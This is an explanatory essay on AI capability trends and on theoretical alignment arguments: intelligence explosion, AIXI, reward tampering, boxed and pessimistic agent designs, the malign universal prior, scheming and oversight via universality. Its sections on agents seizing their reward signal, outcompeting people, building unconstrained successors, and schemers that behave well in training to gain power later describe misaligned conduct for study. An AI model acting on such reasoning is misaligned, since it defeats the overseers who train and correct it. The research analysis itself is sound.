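METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks. These figures cover only a few kinds of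 work.

Mathematics provides evidence of breadth within one field. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, with little adjustment by hand for each. These results would not raise a score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

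Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called the current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But according to The Decoder, he thinks they still can't learn from experience, which matches GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage in 2025. This limitation matters for any claim that these systems are universal learners, because a model can acquire many skills in training and still be poor at acquiring new ones afterwards.

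The results in software and mathematics also do not show how efficiently the models learn, in Chollet's sense. An AI system that proves a new theorem may have learned from far more mathematics than any person could read. To compare its efficiency with a mathematician's, we would need to know how much relevant material the system had trained on and how different the new problem was from that material.

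## Alignment arguments about capability and control

In an intelligence explosion, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a still better one, until machines far exceed human ability. Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that this cannot happen, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems. Other researchers use universal agents such as AIXI to argue that advanced AI would be dangerous, or to design safer agents. Most of these arguments would still work with a learner that is far from universal.

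### Chollet and no free lunch

The part of Chollet's essay that relies on learning theory has three premises:

1. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no problem-solving algorithm outperforms chance across all possible problems.
2. Therefore there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular problems.
3. An intelligence explosion requires a general intelligence that can grow without limit by improving its own "brain".

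Only the first uses a formal notion of universality, namely reliability over all problems. It is true, but an AI system could be dangerous without being reliable in this sense if it were much better than people at things like research, persuasion and breaking into computers. AISafety.info similarly says that such a system has to perform well only in our universe.

The theorem puts almost no limit on this kind of superiority. Suppose a learner predicts yes-or-no labels for 1,000 inputs, one at a time. It starts with a list of a trillion functions and predicts each label by majority vote among those that have matched every label so far. It makes at most 39 mistakes on any function on the list, while random guessing makes 500 on average. Averaged over all the other functions, the learner must do worse than guessing, but by less than 2⁻⁹⁵⁰ mistakes per function.

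The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He ranks predictors by the range of environments in which they do well. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% suits one kind of coin. The frequency counter suits any coin with a fixed bias, a person can also spot repeating patterns, and Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern with a short program. A more general predictor also loses little accuracy when there is nothing to learn. Compared with always saying 50%, the counter loses about 9 extra bits over a million flips of a fair coin, but saves 158,000 bits if the coin lands heads 73% of the time.

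Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving a brain alone would achieve little. Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot, and points to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself. But Go is a favourable case because its exact rules let a program generate unlimited practice, whereas a scientist may have to wait months for an experiment. Yudkowsky also raises a stronger, more general objection when he asks why Chollet's argument would not also prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees.

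None of this shows that an intelligence explosion will happen, and Yudkowsky does not claim that his reply does. Chollet's claim that bottlenecks slow every self-improving process does not depend on the no free lunch theorems. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI system gains by using its improved abilities to improve itself again. If each round gains 90% as much as the one before, the total never exceeds ten times the first gain, but if each gains 110% as much, the total grows until something else stops it. Theorems about universal learners do not determine which case is realistic.

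### Richards's version

Blake Richards, who studies brains and AI at McGill University, made a more careful argument on the podcast The Inside View. Steven Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* quotes it. Richards said that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out an AI system that is good at literally everything, but he acknowledged that the theorem covers all possible tasks, which is "a very different thing" from the tasks people care about. He had no proof for those tasks, but he expected that no single system would fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's visit.

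After this concession, the theorem no longer supports Richards's conclusion, which becomes a forecast about specialisation. He also accepted that an AI system could be as general as a human, and possibly more so, which is enough for the arguments about danger. But his overall view did not change. Krohn (2023), in *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards*, introduces him as someone who thinks that the concept of AGI "isn't real" and that AI poses no existential risk.

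Byrnes replies that the "general" in AGI means "not specific" rather than "universal". He also distinguishes doing a task from building a system that does it. Folding proteins has little in common with directing traffic, but designing and building a machine for each job takes many of the same skills. Byrnes suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann, given 30 years, a laboratory and money to hire people, might have built a machine for either job. An AI system with such skills could build specialised systems whenever it needed them.

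One version of the specialisation argument takes limited resources into account. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* grants that, for any one task, a specialist can probably beat a generalist that uses the same resources. But this does not establish how large the specialist's advantage is, and a generalist with more resources can catch up. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* asks whether a more restrictive theorem might show that it is very hard to build anything that generalises widely. Such a theorem would be relevant to the danger from AI, but the no-free-lunch theorems do not imply it.

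### One learner, any reward

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. AIXI seems to illustrate this, because its formula has a term for the reward and the rest is the same whether people reward it for curing diseases or for spreading them. The argument that capability therefore does not guarantee good goals assumes that one learner performs well whatever the reward, and that advanced AI systems will resemble it in this respect.

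The first assumption is a claim of universality, which is too strong for AIXI because a bad prior can make it perform poorly. But the conclusion requires only one capable learner that would pursue a harmful goal as competently as a harmless one. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learns chess with one reward function and would learn suicide chess, where the aim is to lose, if given another. Neither AIXI nor AlphaZero shows how likely a harmful goal is in practice.

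Giving AIXI a goal is also harder than its formula suggests. The agent receives its reward only as a number, which may stop reflecting what the people who chose the reward want. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) concludes that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it would eventually take control of its reward. The paper credits this argument to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011).

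### Taking control of the reward

Suppose an agent looks after a garden and receives a reward each day after the garden's owner types a score into a computer. The agent could hypothesize that the reward depends on the health of the garden, or that it depends on the number that reaches the computer. As long as the owner scores honestly, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. If the agent types in a high score itself and receives the reward, it has refuted the first hypothesis. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) points out that no observation can refute the second.

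Their argument concerns an agent that plans ahead to achieve a goal it has to learn from its observations. It makes six further assumptions:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong inductive bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
4. Testing that hypothesis costs little.
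5. With a rich enough set of actions, taking control of the signal is probably possible.
6. An advanced agent can usually beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Suppose honest gardening yields a reward of 0.6 a day, control of the keyboard would yield 1 a day forever, and the discount factor is 0.99. If a failed attempt loses the agent one day's reward, trying is worthwhile whenever the agent gives the second hypothesis a probability above about 1.5%. If failure instead leads to permanent shutdown with no further reward, the threshold is 60%. The fourth assumption is therefore important, and human overseers may be able to influence it.

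An agent that controls its reward would still have reason to protect that control. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving people none to grow food.

Only the first and third assumptions concern the agent's class of hypotheses, and neither requires that class to be universal. Two hypotheses are enough if the agent gives both a reasonable probability, so the argument applies to many agents that are far from universal. It does not automatically apply to every universal agent, because a universal class does not guarantee the third assumption. For example, AIXI could have a dogmatic prior under which touching the keyboard leads to zero reward forever.

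One objection is that whether an agent tampers with its reward function depends on the agent's design. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes agents that judge future plans by their current reward function. If such an agent rewrote the function to give the maximum reward for everything, it would neglect its original task. The current function gives that outcome a low score, so the agent has no incentive to rewrite it. The agent might still feed the function false information, for example by covering a camera.

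Another objection is that a trained agent may not pursue reward, which Cohen discusses in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Training might instead produce an agent that likes healthy gardens. Studying AIXI cannot settle this question because AIXI maximises reward by definition, while engineers who train a network only use reward to adjust its weights.

### A sealed room

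The 2019 paper proposes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a variant of AIXI. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and types replies and rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door. BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode, and it cannot affect the outside world until all of that reward has arrived, so power over the outside world would not increase that reward.

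A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from them. If the prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and has finite entropy, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, with probability 1. The probability that BoMAI defers to the mentor falls to zero.

The safety result needs a further assumption, because BoMAI might adopt a false hypothesis in which its reward depends on later events outside the room. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise hypotheses that need more memory, and assume that hypotheses that predict accurately despite this error need more memory than a correct one. BoMAI then probably has no incentive to seek outside power in the long run, though it may have one early on.

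The performance guarantee requires a hypothesis class broad enough to include the truth, which makes BoMAI "not remotely tractable". A practical version would lose that guarantee. The reason for ending the episode when the door opens would still apply because it doesn't require a universal prior, though it does require that the room stay sealed and that the system optimize only for the current episode.

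### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that considers only its most probable hypotheses, enough to cover a share β of the total probability, say 99%. It chooses the policy whose worst-case value under those hypotheses is highest. It sometimes lets a mentor act instead, and always does so if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. It has the same long-run performance guarantee as BoMAI.

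Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened before. Consider a copy of the true environment that gives zero reward forever once E occurs. Until then the copy makes the same predictions as the truth, so experience never changes their relative weights. If the copy is among the hypotheses the agent considers, causing E has a worst case of zero, and the agent avoids it. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time is at most

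(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the weight of the copy relative to it. If w is ½ and c is 1/1,000, a risk of at most 1% requires a β of 99.9995%. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, β must be closer to 1 than any practical calculation could keep track of. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period, which would raise w before the agent takes over.

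The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it, but the theorem still allows the agent to help bring about an event that the mentor alone would probably have avoided. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice as much reward as tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. The mentor acting alone would probably never cause E, but with the agent it happens with probability 1, however high β is. A very pessimistic agent rarely takes the final step to E itself, so the mentor must usually take it.

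This theorem needs only a class that contains the true environment and the altered copy for each event of interest, not the class of all programs. Cohen and Hutter use hypotheses that programs can simulate within limits on time and memory, which restricts the guarantee to events that a program can recognise within related limits. Even with these limits, the calculation is intractable unless the class is very simple.

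### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect by changing the range of rewards. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large, so an agent used to good rewards sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. The agent normally maximises expected reward, but a mentor takes over whenever the best expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

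The safety argument relies on a feature of Solomonoff's prior that can look like a defect. However long the sun has risen, the prior keeps some weight on programs that change their behaviour at the first occurrence of a simply described event. If one in a million of the agent's remaining probability is on "−L forever after E", and L is 3 million, any action that causes E has a value of about −2 at most. The agent never takes such an action by choice. In general, if a program of K(E) bits can recognise E, and

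L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a constant C, the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one has no failure probability. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must cause E at least 36 times before the agent can cause it by choice.

The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. But the bound on its shortfall grows with L², so more safety means a weaker performance guarantee. For example, with a 20-bit event, one mentor, a discount factor of 0.99, a true environment of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and C ignored, the agent may call the mentor up to about 7 billion times under the safety rule, and the performance bound is uninformative for the first 3 × 10⁴³ steps. The agent may do much better than these bounds, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The constant C depends on the universal machine, and each additional bit doubles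 the L required.

The agent cannot distinguish good new events from bad ones. If curing a disease is a simply described event that no mentor can bring about, a large L also prevents the agent from bringing it about. Even reaching step 2²⁰ counts as a new event, because that number has a short description.

Of the three designs, this one relies most on a universal prior, because the prior must contain a disaster scenario for every simple event. It is also incomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the time limits from the 2020 paper would make it computable, but it would be very slow and would protect only against events that a program can recognise quickly. They also suggest that neural networks may approximate Solomonoff induction well enough to make the design practical. But a bias towards repetition, like the one found in untrained networks, gives little reason to expect that a network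 would keep taking every simply described catastrophe into account.

Finally, the agent might build a successor that lacks its constraints. A mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The theorem rules out building such a successor only if the mentors never build one themselves and a short enough program can recognise the act of building it.

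## Alignment arguments about what a learner will infer

Ebtekar and Cohen's safer agent relies on the fact that Solomonoff's prior always gives some weight to programs that change their behaviour at a moment that is simple to describe. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a similar feature makes the prior dangerous. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings in those universes might choose the moment of change to influence whoever uses the prior.

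### Reasoners inside short programs

Xu (2020) sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It has four main premises:

1. Solomonoff's predictor M penalises long programs but not slow ones, so simulating an entire universe can be a short way to generate data.
2. Some simple universes give rise to beings with goals.
3. Some of those beings will realise that their universe contributes to M, and will want to influence people who make decisions with M.
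4. They can make their universe output an accurate copy of those people's data, and then alter the output when an important decision comes.

If all four are true, such beings may control a substantial part of M's forecasts at important decisions.

Xu illustrates the first premise with an invented programming language in which every letter of code must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs in this language is to put the whole program in quotes and use a single command to run it as ordinary Python. A safety feature of the invented language would not help, because nearly all the computation happens in Python. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs a stream of data may do so by simulating another universe.

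Such a universe may need very little code. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off by a simple rule. Xu guesses that 16 bytes could specify the game, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a cell from which to read the output.

A program that simulates our own universe may be short too, but it must also locate one particular camera on one particular planet. The beings can instead concentrate on the data that matter to them. Xu guesses that they would care about the universes whose version of M favours them, between one in a million and one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. If so, they have an advantage of 30 to 40 bits on the decisions they target.

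Xu argues that a program that predicts accurately and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because its code does not have to specify the switch. The switch follows from the beings' decisions, which follow from the laws of their universe.

The regret bound limits how often the beings could succeed. If an honest 1,000-bit program predicts every bit with certainty, M loses at most about 1,000 bits in total, so it can give the actual bit a probability below 1 in 1,000 at most about 100 times. But one false forecast might lead people to do something irreversible. If people act on M's forecasts, the later data also depend on M, which no program can compute, so there may be no honest program for the bound to apply to.

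### What the beings would need to know

Michael Cohen, who helped design BoMAI, objects that the beings could not know how to control their universe's output. In the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen considers a Turing machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The output never affects the rest of the machine, so the beings cannot learn from observation which instructions it has. A guess at all 80 has one chance in 3⁸⁰ of being right, a penalty of about 127 bits.

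Christiano replied that the beings do not have to guess the whole rule, because they could try many likely output channels at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized patterns or creating particles with unprecedented energies. An honest program has a similar problem, because only a tiny fraction of output rules read the data from one particular camera. He seems right about which comparison matters, but neither side calculated the two fractions.

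nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a more serious difficulty. M is incomputable, so beings inside a program cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use a computable approximation. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates irrelevant galaxies before it produces any useful output is extremely slow. The beings can therefore influence M but not predict how people would use it, while they can predict the users of practical methods but have little influence over those methods.

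One reply in the comments compares the beings to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government will weigh the advice without building a copy of it. This is a good answer to the claim that influence requires an exact simulation, but it does not explain why a practical method would give such slow programs much weight.

Wyeth (2025), a former critic of the argument, now finds no obvious logical flaw in it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* notes that M's hypotheses do not assume that anyone is running M on a computer. The data might come from inside a star, so a program for our universe needs some bits to specify a decision-maker's sensors. Simulators who care only about decision-makers get most of this information without extra code.

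Wyeth still guesses that M is not malign in practice, because the argument depends on strong assumptions about the simulators' universe. That universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide enormous computing power. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators.

### Does a time limit help?

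A speed prior that divides each program's weight by its running time may not exclude the simulators. A program that takes 10⁶⁰ steps loses only about 200 bits of weight, which could be less than it gains by being shorter than competing programs. A strict time limit would exclude the simulation.

However, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that a fast program could reach the same forecasts without simulating a universe. It could reason abstractly about how likely aliens are to have built many copies of Earth and what they would want people on those copies to see. A commenter objects that the program would still have to work out what the aliens would show those people, which might require simulating the aliens.

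In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposes a mixture of all programs within fixed limits on length and running time. The mixture has a regret bound much like M's, so it must predict well overall. Another replies that a program with its own goals could also predict well overall and make false forecasts only on the occasions that matter.

Some versions of the argument do not use Solomonoff induction. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines people asking an honest oracle whether to go to war with an alien civilisation. By any normal calculation, the oracle would forecast that the people will be glad they fought. But if it concludes that it is probably in a simulation, its forecast depends on what the simulators are likely to do next.

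In a review of Xu's post, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy similarly argues that this vulnerability requires only three things: a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to estimate what simulators would want. On this view, neural networks could be vulnerable too.

A strict time limit therefore rules out the version of the argument that relies on simulating universes, but not necessarily the version that relies on abstract reasoning. The second version requires the learner to find a hypothesis that reasons about simulators and give it more weight than ordinary predictors of the same data. None of these discussions shows that a learner of practical size would do so.

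### Scheming and the number of possible goals

A model is scheming if it behaves well during training in order to gain power later for some goal of its own. Evan Hubinger argued in 2022 that training may favour such models because they are simple, and Joe Carlsmith examined the case at length in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards good behaviour, whatever goal produces it.
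2. A capable model with almost any long-term goal would behave well in training if that helped it to pursue the goal later.
3. A model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to behave equally well.
4. Training tends to find the kind of model that is more numerous, or whose goals are simpler.

It follows that training tends to produce schemers. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, in which there are "lots of ways" to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have reason to think training avoids it.

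Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. The network generalised even though, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, almost every function that fits those problems is wrong about nearly all of the other 100 million or so.

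Training can also find the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these networks were often close to those found by ordinary training, which in one case produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

Hubinger answers that the count should cover the possible settings of a network instead of the functions it can compute. Suppose a network's settings take 100 bits. A function that needs 20 of them leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce it. A function that needs 60 bits has only 2⁴⁰ settings, about a trillion times fewer. Counting this way gives simple functions more weight, which implies that networks will generalise. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes adds that counting and simplicity are then two ways to describe the same prior.

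This answer saves the counting argument from the example of addition, but it makes the conclusion depend on how we measure simplicity. Suppose an honest model needs 500 bits to specify its goal from nothing. A schemer needs 20 bits for its goal and 100 bits for the strategy of pretending, and it takes 1,000 extra computing steps. With these invented figures, the costs in bits are:

| Measure of simplicity | Honest model | Schemer |
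|---|---|---|
| Length from nothing | 500 | 120 |
| Length if the model already has a concept of what users want, which it can refer to in 30 bits | 30 | 120 |
| Length from nothing, plus the logarithm of the extra steps | 500 | 130 |
| Length from nothing, plus one bit for each extra step | 500 | 1,120 |

The schemer is simpler by the first and third measures, and the honest model by the other two. The last measure is like counting the weights in a network that uses each weight only once, so that extra computation requires extra weights. According to *Some problems with making induction benign*, Christiano thinks such networks are probably safe from malign reasoners. Language models reuse the same weights for every token, so this argument does not fully apply to them.

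Any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) makes this precise for finite sets of hypotheses. A prior that favours schemers and one that favours honest models can therefore both count as a preference for simplicity, so we need evidence about training to choose between them.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a related point with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord of the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we say how we draw the chord.

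A commenter replies that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any reasonable measure. The post's author answers that this is another counting argument, now about measures, and compares it to evolution, which often produces animals with legs even though most DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without them.

More training data helps only if it can distinguish the two kinds of model. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on that side. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes fixed this. But this agent could not scheme. Byrnes points out that a capable schemer would give the right answer in the new episodes too, so those episodes would not be evidence against it.

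Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have goals separate from their behaviour, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less. Their addition example is a good reason to reject a simple count of functions, but it is not enough to support such a low figure, because ordinary training may not expose a schemer the way addition problems can expose a wrong rule.

### A tea drinker with two sets of preferences

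A learner that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly may still fail to infer what that person wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents preferences, and a planner p, which turns those preferences into behaviour, the policy π = p(R).

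Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. Two explanations fit:

- Fully rational: tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and the person takes the drink worth more.
- Fully anti-rational: tea is worth 0 and coffee 1, and the person takes the drink worth less.

Both explanations predict tea every time, so further observations never change their relative weights. If an assistant gives each explanation a probability of ½, serving tea and serving coffee both have an expected value of ½. Asking the person does not show which explanation is correct, because speech is also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could produce misleading answers.

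The no-free-lunch part of the result assumes that we observe only behaviour and allow any planner. Then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always chooses tea fits every preference. Wolpert's theorem concerns predictions about unseen cases, but here we cannot infer the reward function even if we know what the person would do in every situation.

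A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem, because the rational and anti-rational explanations are almost equally simple. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove a more general result. Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits a person's behaviour takes K bits. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy, so those K bits and a short fixed routine are enough to describe the policy.

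Another short routine can turn this policy into a reward function that gives 1 for every action the person would take and 0 for any other. With a fully rational planner, this reward function reproduces the policy. The explanation that the person wants to do exactly what they do therefore takes at most K + c bits, where c does not depend on the person. The true explanation may well be longer, since it has to separate the person's preferences from their biases. An assistant that accepted the shorter explanation would help a compulsive gambler keep gambling.

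The best objection is that people infer each other's preferences every day, usually well enough to buy presents or notice regret. Armstrong and Mindermann can accept this, because people share assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour, such as the assumption that someone who regrets a choice may have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that observations alone cannot supply them. Picking a programming language in which the true explanation is short would only build the assumptions into the language.

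The theorem therefore leaves open whether machines can learn human values. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the anti-rational tea drinker, but separating the gambler's preferences from the compulsion requires more detailed assumptions.

### An overseer who knows what the model knows

In 2019, Christiano used "universality" in a different sense, to describe a property of an overseer. Suppose a model recommends a drug and its calculations indicate a 90% chance of serious harm, but the overseer estimates 5% and approves the recommendation. The overseer lacks information that the model has, so training on the overseer's approval could reward harmful advice.

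To make this precise, let C be a computation, such as a trained model, and let X be some unknown quantity. Let a be the overseer's estimate of X, and c the estimate we would ascribe to C. The overseer dominates C if

E[X | a, c] = a

for every question and every reasonable way to ascribe beliefs to C. Here E is our own expectation, so once we know a, learning c would not change our minds. The overseer is universal for a class of computations if it dominates all of them. In the drug example, learning about the 90% would change our estimate, so that overseer is not universal.

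Christiano wanted this property for iterated amplification, a proposal in which a person works with many copies of an AI system to oversee the training of the next one. The argument assumes that the person and the copies together know everything the new model knows, and that training makes the model act on their judgement. Under these assumptions, the model could not use hidden knowledge to win approval for a harmful action. If it contained a reasoner like the one in the malign-prior argument, the person and the copies would also know whatever that reasoner knew.

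This is close to universal optimality, with the computations in the class as competitors, but it compares knowledge instead of losses on data. It is also less precise, because a computation has no explicit list of beliefs. Nobody would say that a table of random digits knows next week's share prices just because it happens to match them. Christiano excluded such cases by requiring the ascription of beliefs to be "reasonable", but he did not give a complete formal definition of that term.

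A stronger objection is that a model may use knowledge in a form that no feasible inspection can reveal, as with pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can learn. A possible reply is that the overseer only has to understand the programs that training produces, and can follow the training as it happens. That makes the goal easier, but a long search could still find a useful method that nobody understands. Christiano gave reasons to hope that a large enough team could be universal, but did not prove this for any practical overseer.

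### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume realisability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. A real-world agent usually cannot satisfy this condition, because its environment contains the agent itself and is much larger than any simulation it could run. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, first published in 2018, aims to prove under more realistic assumptions that AI systems are aligned. In the review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the malign-prior problem also needs a theory with such assumptions, because a real learner can reason about simulators but cannot simulate their universes exactly.

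Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed one approach, infra-Bayesianism, from 2020. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For a single hypothesis H, the agent follows a worst-case rule like that of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, and chooses the policy π that achieves

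max over π of min over μ in H of V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the value of π if μ is the true distribution.

For example, suppose an agent can bet on each bit of a sequence, gaining 1 if right, losing 1 if wrong, and getting 0 if it does not bet. Its hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is a 1, while the others can be anything. If it bets on 1 in the even rounds and does not bet in the odd ones, it earns an average of ½ per round. This holds even if the odd-numbered bits come from a diagonal construction that runs the agent's own program. The agent has no exact model of that environment, but its partial description is still correct.

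The agent also has to learn which partial descriptions are true. The aim is to prove a regret bound, which means that if the environment fits some hypothesis in the class, the agent should eventually do nearly as well as that hypothesis guarantees. Such a bound is impossible for some classes because an early mistake may be irreversible, as with the fatal door. In earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy dealt with this by letting the agent hand risky choices to a human adviser, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to a mentor.

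Kosoy thinks that a reliable defence against malign hypotheses probably also requires abandoning hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. In a later version of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses instead describe the physical world and the computations that take place in it. A hypothesis about our universe would then not need extra bits to specify which camera the data come from, so simulators would lose one of their main advantages. They might still have others, such as being able to concentrate on important decisions.

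The worst-case rule works only if the partial descriptions are informative. If an agent knows only that each bit could be 0 or 1, its best guarantee in the betting game is zero, which it can get by never betting. A description that is too specific may be false, and then its guarantee does not apply. The theory therefore assumes that the agent has a true and useful partial model of the world, which is a weaker assumption than having a complete one. Practical agents would need efficient algorithms for finding such descriptions, and the general theory does not supply them.
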